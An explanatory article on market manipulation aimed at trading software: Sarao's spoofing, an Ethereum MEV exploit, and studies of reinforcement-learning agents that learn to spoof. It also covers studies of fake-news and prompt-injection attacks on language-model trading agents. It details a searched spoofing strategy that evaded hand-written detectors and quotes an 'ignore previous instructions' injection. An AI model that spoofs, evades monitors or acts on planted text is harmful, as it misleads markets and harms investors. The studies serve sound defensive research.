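Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, misled other traders with orders he intended to cancel. He traded E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index. His program placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the best ask, then moved them with the market so that they stayed visible but were rarely filled. These orders gave the impression of heavy selling, and when other traders lowered their prices in response, Sarao could profit from smaller, genuine trades.

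He used the program on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, later calculated that his false orders that day were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the visible sell side of the order book. It estimated his trading profit for the day at about $879,000.

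A 2010 joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not mention Sarao and focused on a different seller, a mutual fund company whose execution algorithm was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, even though much of this volume came from traders who weren't willing to hold what it was selling.

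In a 2017 Journal of Finance paper, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined the exchange's transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This supports the explanation that one very large sale overwhelmed traders who were behaving as usual.

The timing also makes it hard to blame Sarao for the crash. He switched his program off at about 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the E-mini then fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45. He may have helped to create the imbalance that left the market vulnerable, as the CFTC argued. But in a 2017 reconstruction of the crash, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin found it highly unlikely that his orders caused it.

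Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. In 2020, a US judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served and a year of home confinement.

### Bait for cryptocurrency bots

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at MIT, took far more money from a few bots in 12 seconds. On the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger for cryptocurrency, transactions wait in an open queue before the network adds them in blocks. "Sandwich" bots search the queue for large purchases. A bot buys the same token first, waits for the large purchase to push up the price, and immediately sells.

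In April 2023, the brothers placed eight purchases in the queue as bait, and several bots prepared to sandwich them. Up to this point, it was an indirect attack that anyone could have carried out. But if the network had processed the transactions in the bots' chosen order, the bots would have profited.

The brothers also ran a validator, a computer that takes its turn to propose the next block. Before an intermediary called a relay reveals a block's contents, the validator normally has to sign a commitment to publish the block unchanged. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), the brothers' validator signed a block header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.

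BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports that the network then rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to submit one of their own. In it, they kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the same tokens. The bots pushed up the price, the brothers sold to them, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens and a loss of about $25 million. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, then worth less than $2,000. The attack therefore needed a flaw in the relay and a validator's control over the order of transactions, as well as predictable victims.

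US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related conspiracies. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and on November 16, 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them both. Her decision provides for closing the case, and US prosecutors generally can't appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury deadlocks.

Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that at a hearing before the ruling, prosecutors argued that switching the bait from a purchase to a sale was a deception. Clarke disagreed, reasoning that placing a transaction in a public queue does not promise that it will go through. She also reasoned that the false fields in the signature could not have influenced the relay, since it never checked them. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment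 with no terms of use" and compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg. Eisenberg had drained the crypto exchange Mango Markets in 2022 by inflating the price that its software used to value his collateral, and a judge threw out the charges in 2025.

Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed another crime. Her ruling also relied on the market lacking the rules and safeguards of a regulated one, so it gives little protection to someone who tries a similar trick on a stock exchange.

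### Knight Capital's software error

Trading software can also lose large sums without being attacked. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because its staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. An old function on that server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The system made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Other traders profited, but none of them had caused the error. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls on its orders.

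### Where outguessing ends and manipulation begins

Predicting an algorithm and trading on the prediction is normally legal. For example, a trader who notices from public data that someone buys heavily every afternoon may buy in the morning. Sending a false signal to change what the algorithm does is a legal problem, although the US and the EU define the offence differently.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in US futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling orders is not itself illegal, and honest market makers do it constantly. Byrd notes that merely reckless trading is not spoofing under CFTC guidance. Larsen and Veiby's small purchases would probably fall outside the definition, because the two men wanted those orders to be filled. Other US rules against manipulation might still have applied.

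Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading impression of supply, demand or price. A passage quoted in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, expressly includes orders from trading algorithms that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. The Norwegian law that applied to Larsen and Veiby came from an earlier EU directive with a similar definition. Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett, explains that lawmakers based the test on effects because they expected intent to be hard to prove.

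A test of this kind can be too broad. In one of the Norwegian court's examples, an investor splits a large purchase into small orders to keep the price from rising. This misleads other traders about the real demand, but the judges were sure that lawmakers had not meant to ban it. Execution algorithms such as LOXM do much the same thing.

Intent is even harder to show when a learning system places the orders. Sarao left plenty of evidence, including a complaint to software developers that other traders kept hitting his "spoofs". An RL policy leaves no such message, and its weights do not record why it cancelled an order. Its developer may have trained it only to make a profit. Byrd therefore suggests that a trading agent that learns to spoof by accident might not break current US law. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a firm that saw its agent spoofing in tests and used it anyway.

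### Agents that discover spoofing

Before Byrd, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had shown that spoofing can be the best strategy for a trader who only wants to make money. Its model had eight states, combining four levels of growth in the trader's portfolio with two market conditions. In some states, nobody was willing to trade with an honest order, but spoofing could change that. When honest and manipulative trades both carried a penalty of 1 point, spoofing was among the best actions in most states. Raising the penalty for manipulation to 4.53 points made honest trading best in every state. Reducing how often spoofing worked, even to one time in ten, did not have the same effect.

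Martínez-Miranda's team calculated these strategies from known rules rather than having an agent learn them by trading. The model also applies the higher cost to every manipulative act. If a regulator caught only one act in ten, the fine would have to be roughly ten times as large to have the same average effect.

Byrd's profit-seeking trader did discover spoofing by trial and error, mostly at the expense of fast traders that watched the order book. Besides reducing its reward when a neural network judged that its orders resembled spoofing, Byrd tried a method that left the reward alone and changed how the trader picked its next action:

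P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) × [1 − score(a)])

Here Q(s, a) is the trader's estimate of the long-term profit from action a in state s. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the trader's recent actions would resemble spoofing if it took action a next. Suppose two actions both have a Q of 2, but one scores 0 and the other 0.9. The trader would pick the first 86% of the time. Without the score, it would pick each half the time.

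With this method, the trader earned $21,871 a day and its average score was 0.043, both slightly better than with the reduced reward. Byrd concludes that the trader stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the other traders' results leave some doubt. The fast traders lost about $84,000 a day on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the experimental trader had no way to place and cancel orders. The new strategy may have been a form of manipulation that the network didn't detect.

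That network had learned from one hand-written spoofing program. In about 522,000 sequences, it missed that program's spoofing once and raised 36 false alarms, but this accuracy is little evidence of how well it would detect strategies it had never encountered. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the network recognises.

### Testing the controls around a trading agent

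A broker can also check an agent's orders without changing how the agent learns. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such controls in a simulated market. Some were gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, and others were detectors, which look for suspicious patterns afterwards.

Two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, first did honest trading tasks in 1,680 sessions. Neither model spoofed. Every alert came from a model accidentally trading with itself, which Sonnet did in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without gates. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. The gates reduced it to zero because they reject any order that would trade with the same account. They also cut Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%, mainly by limiting how many price levels it could use at once. Since these models were not learning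 from their profits, this is only weak evidence about RL traders.

The team also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the detectors, but Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. They then used a simple search program instead. Each strategy displayed between two and eight orders, made a small trade on the other side of the market and cancelled whatever remained of the displayed orders. The program tried 80 strategies at a time, rewarding those that gained from the market's reaction and penalising those that set off alerts.

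The strategies it found triggered none of the hand-written detection rules in 2,400 test sessions. One placed two orders of 40 lots but cancelled the first before submitting the second. When its small trade took place, only one of the two large orders was on display, five price steps from the best price, and the rules covered only orders within three. This strategy gained about 81% as much as a fixed spoofing script that had set off an alert every time.

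Nandi and colleagues also tried an RL method, which did not clearly outperform random search when both had 80 trials. With 800 trials, the RL method found better strategies when there were no gates, but improved little when the gates capped the total size of an account's orders.

The table compares the main controls. Depth means the typical number of lots that other traders offer at the best price.

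| Control | Effect on the searched strategies | Cost to honest traders |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written detection rules | Flagged 0 of 2,400 sessions | No false alerts in 500 sessions |
| Ratio of orders to trades | Flagged 1,816 of 2,400 sessions | Flagged 22 of 100 sessions of a large market maker |
| Learned detector | Flagged all 2,400 sessions | Flagged 15 of 100 sessions of the same market maker |
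| Cap on waiting orders at twice the depth | Cut the best gain by about 37% to 44% | A patient market maker traded 31% less; execution algorithms barely changed |
| Cap on waiting orders at the depth itself | Cut the best gain by about 59% to 67% | Shut out large market makers almost entirely |

The learned detector did best, but it had trained on strategies of the same type. It relied heavily on all of them trading by market order, so a spoofer who waited for others to trade with them might be harder to catch. The percentages for the caps compare the best results of separate searches, and they depend on how the simulated market reacts. When only orders near the best price could move the market, the looser cap removed between 0% and 24% of the gain.

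Even without a cap, the searched strategies lost money overall because their small trades cost more than they gained from the market's reaction. Some honest market makers gained more from that reaction than the spoofing strategies did. A control that stops displayed orders from moving prices would therefore also reduce honest traders' gains.

A broker could also misread an absence of alerts. One detection rule flagged groups of orders totalling at least three times the depth, but the looser cap blocked anything above twice the depth, so under that cap the rule could never raise an alert, however the agent behaved.

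The gates resemble the checks required by the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital violated, although the rule doesn't prescribe these particular caps. The gates would have done little against Larsen and Veiby, whose small purchases traded immediately and left no orders to cancel. Timber Hill changed how its program set prices, which removed the weakness they had exploited.

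## Fake news fed to language-model trading agents

Sarao and the Norwegian day traders misled trading software by placing orders. Some newer programs also read headlines and social media posts, so anyone who can publish text may be able to mislead them without trading.

These agents run on a general-purpose language model such as GPT or Claude. At each decision, the model receives market data and recent news, and replies with an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write this as

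π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

where m is the market data, x is the text, and the action is to buy, sell or hold. The two prices are levels at which the agent would close its position to secure a gain or limit a loss.

Developers partly trained the language models behind these trading agents by RL, as with negotiating agents, but usually not by rewarding good trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews 15 published designs and describes one of them, FLAG-Trader, as combining a language model with RL. Attacks on the other designs are weak evidence about how vulnerable policies are if they learned to trade by trial and error.

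In late September 2026, the US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Customers choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and instruct it in plain English, for example to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version.

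Roberts writes that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same figure as uses of Robinhood's tools. Those uses presumably include looking up a price, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents trade. Large financial firms still rarely let AI trade on its own.

### Two hoaxes that moved markets

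In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release service Internet Wire, emailed the service posing as a representative of Emulex, a technology company. He got it to issue a release claiming that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that its chief executive had resigned and that it was lowering its reported earnings. According to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, several news organisations republished the release the next day. Within 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61. The SEC (2000) calculated that Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value. Jakob later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, according to the SEC's *Christopher Wolf*.

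On April 23, 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Associated Press account on Twitter and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

Both hoaxes reached traders through a channel they had reason to trust. Wang and Saxena asked what an attacker could do with only an ordinary public account.

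### Why false facts worked better than commands

The main tests used a GPT-4o-mini agent that followed price trends in 15 US stocks, including Apple, Nvidia and ExxonMobil. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares it traded. Without a false news item, none of the agent's 150 repeated decisions changed, so chance does not explain the results.

The study varied the manipulation technique and the event the attacker faked separately. The table compares five techniques with injected commands such as "ignore previous instructions".

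| What the attacker adds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false fact, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| All five techniques, on average | 61.7% |
| Injected commands, on average | 13.8% |

An injected command conflicts with the agent's instructions to follow its trading strategy, but a fake report that police have arrested the chief executive does not, because those instructions tell the agent to act on news. The comparison slightly understates how well commands work, since a quarter of them targeted tools the agent didn't have. The rest succeeded 16.2% of the time.

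Fake regulatory news changed 67% of decisions on average, compared with 26% for fake stories about investor mood. But a rumour about export controls succeeded 87% of the time, and one about an SEC investigation only 29%. Good news worked better than bad news, which Wang and Saxena attribute to the agent usually having no shares to sell.

Two false claims worked on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One was that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other was that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a test on three stocks, adding as many as 240 other headlines gave no protection, though none of them contradicted the false one.

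Removing the source or the urgent opening from the arrest story reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility instead of evidence. They tested each wording of that story only five times, on one stock, so the conclusion needs wider support. If it holds, filtering out such signs would be a poor defence, because real breaking news has them too.

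An attacker would also benefit from knowing what the agent was about to do. Made-up indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy and the real indicators supported the purchase.

### Hiding the false item among real news

In most of these tests, a label marked the false item as adversarial. Wang and Saxena then gave four models the 12 strongest fake events twice, once with the label and once as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed.

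| Model | Decisions changed, with label | Decisions changed, blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appeared immune only when the label was present. The item's position in the feed also changed, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that tested Claude only with labelled attacks would have badly underestimated the risk, because a real attacker has no reason to add a label.

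Stronger models offered limited protection. Five of the strongest attacks, with labels, changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's. Wang and Saxena conclude that better reasoning is not a defence, but despite the similar averages, GPT-5 did better against the most dangerous attack, specific false facts, which succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o and 43% against GPT-5. It did worse against made-up indicators, which never succeeded against GPT-4o but succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5. The study did not include the newer models that Robinhood offers.

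Changing an agent's decisions doesn't necessarily cost its owner money. In a two-month replay of six stocks, an agent with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money received false good news throughout. It finished $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, largely because one stock rose sharply. Repeated reports of an arrest cost it $309. The attacker had no control over how prices moved after the agent traded. To profit, the attacker would need capital to trade ahead of the agent, and one small account's trades would hardly move the price.

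### Altered news and altered records

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested subtler fakes. Their program takes real news about Bitcoin and changes a detail, such as a figure or a cause, then rewrites the text if a detector would flag it. It picks each type of change with a probability proportional to

1 + αh

where h is the number of times that type has already altered the agent's decision, and α sets how strongly past success counts. An outsider would have to infer h from the agent's trades.

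Over 60 days of market data from 2023, the program changed 16 of the agent's daily decisions (26.67%). But it also edited the agent's instructions, for instance to make the agent overconfident, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do. Without those edits, the program changed 14 decisions, and the agent earned 39.36%, more than the 23.50% it earned without any attack. Giving the agent a summary of recent prices and similar past periods reduced the number of decisions the full attack changed from 16 to 11.

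*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks, with $5,000 per agent and no trading fees. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with real news. Coordinated fake news reduced its return to 5.26%. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.83% under the same attack. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal return, but elsewhere they report a normal return of about 1%, so it is unclear how the fake news affected this agent.

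The worst loss in *TradeTrap* came from a direct attack that required access to the agent's software. The researchers made the software report the same number of shares however many the second agent sold. The agent kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61%. Editing the first agent's instructions cut its return to 0.89%, and adding false trades to its records cut it to 1.88%. An attacker who can only publish news could not carry out any of these attacks.

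### From one headline to a market crash

One small agent that sells on a false report barely affects the price. The larger worry is that thousands of agents might use a few similar models to read the same feeds and all sell at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by Wang and Saxena simulates this scenario.

They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares. The similar rumour in their other study succeeded only 29% of the time, but most of those agents had no shares to sell.

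All three models also sold every time they were given the Emulex release with another company's name in it. Luna almost always held after the AP tweet, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama and in 96% when it said "the President". It apparently recognised the old hoax when Obama was named, which would not help it with a new hoax.

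The simulated market trades one stock with a true value of $100. Selling pushes the price down, and value traders respond by buying 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is too low. If others sell F shares per second, the price settles when the two flows balance, at a fall of about

F / 80 dollars

If an ordinary seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, the formula gives a price fall of $2.50, close to the 2.6% in the simulation. A group of 400 agents owns the same number of shares in total, but each agent decides once every four minutes and sells all its shares in one order. If the headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents and they all sell, they sell about 467 shares per second, and the formula gives a fall of $5.83. The simulated price fell by 9.6% on average, probably because orders arrived in clusters and the price became more sensitive as it moved.

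Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

These numbers depend on the agents acting at nearly the same time. When their decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Dividing each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Sharing a model can also be an advantage if the model is cautious. A market of Luna agents did not react to the AP tweet.

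The simulation represents a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, a crash took up to 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts would be enough, if they all traded one stock on the same model's decisions. That condition is hard to meet, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, whereas real customers own different stocks, choose different models and give them different instructions. Robinhood's figures do not include how many agents hold any one stock.

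The other simulated traders are also simpler than real ones. The value traders always know the correct price and keep buying however far it falls, which limits the damage. On the other hand, the company never denies the story. The simulation shows how correlated selling could crash a thin market, but it can't show how likely this is on a real exchange.

### Second sources, hard limits and automatic halts

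None of the 15 designs in the review checks both where a story came from and whether another source confirms it. Seven have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are academic designs, and commercial products may have better controls. Robinhood, for example, gives each agent a separate account and lets customers limit how much the agent can trade at a time.

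Wang and Saxena added three controls to their simulated market. The table shows the average maximum price drop with 400 DeepSeek agents, both after the fake headline and in a crash started by another large seller.

| Control | After the fake headline | In a crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
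| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source works only if that source is independent. Several news organisations republished the Emulex release, so an agent that only counted outlets would have treated the story as confirmed. Checking the sender would have failed in 2013, because the fake tweet came from the AP's real account. When this control did not cover half of the 400 simulated agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

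Having several models discuss the same story is also no substitute for a second source. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a single model and 74% of the time against three analyst models that debated before a trader model decided. When three analysts instead reported separately to an aggregator, the success rate fell to 9%. The 9% figure comes from eight stocks, and all three analysts read the same feed.

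The simulation caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. These limits can't prevent the first wave of selling, because the agents sell in response to the headline before they have lost anything. Replacing the loss limit with a stop-loss that sells automatically made the selling much worse. In 400 of 450 tests, each round of sales triggered another until the price had fallen by more than half.

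The automatic halt freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without consulting the model. Skipping the model saves time, since TradingAgents, a widely used design, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. During calm hours, the halt also interrupted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Every agent in the simulation had the halt, but a customer who adopted it alone would still be hurt by everyone else's selling.

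US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays 5% away from its recent average. This pause never started in 300 simulated runs with the headline, because the agents sold over several minutes and the average fell along with the price. The caps on waiting orders that Nandi's team tested would not help much either, since these agents sell immediately instead of leaving orders waiting.

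Robinhood's customers can require the agent to ask before each trade or shut it off at any time, according to Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Predicts That AI Agents Will Catch Up to Human Traders*. Requiring approval lets the customer question a story before the agent sells. The shut-off is a weaker safeguard, because a customer who lets the agent trade overnight may be asleep when a false report arrives.
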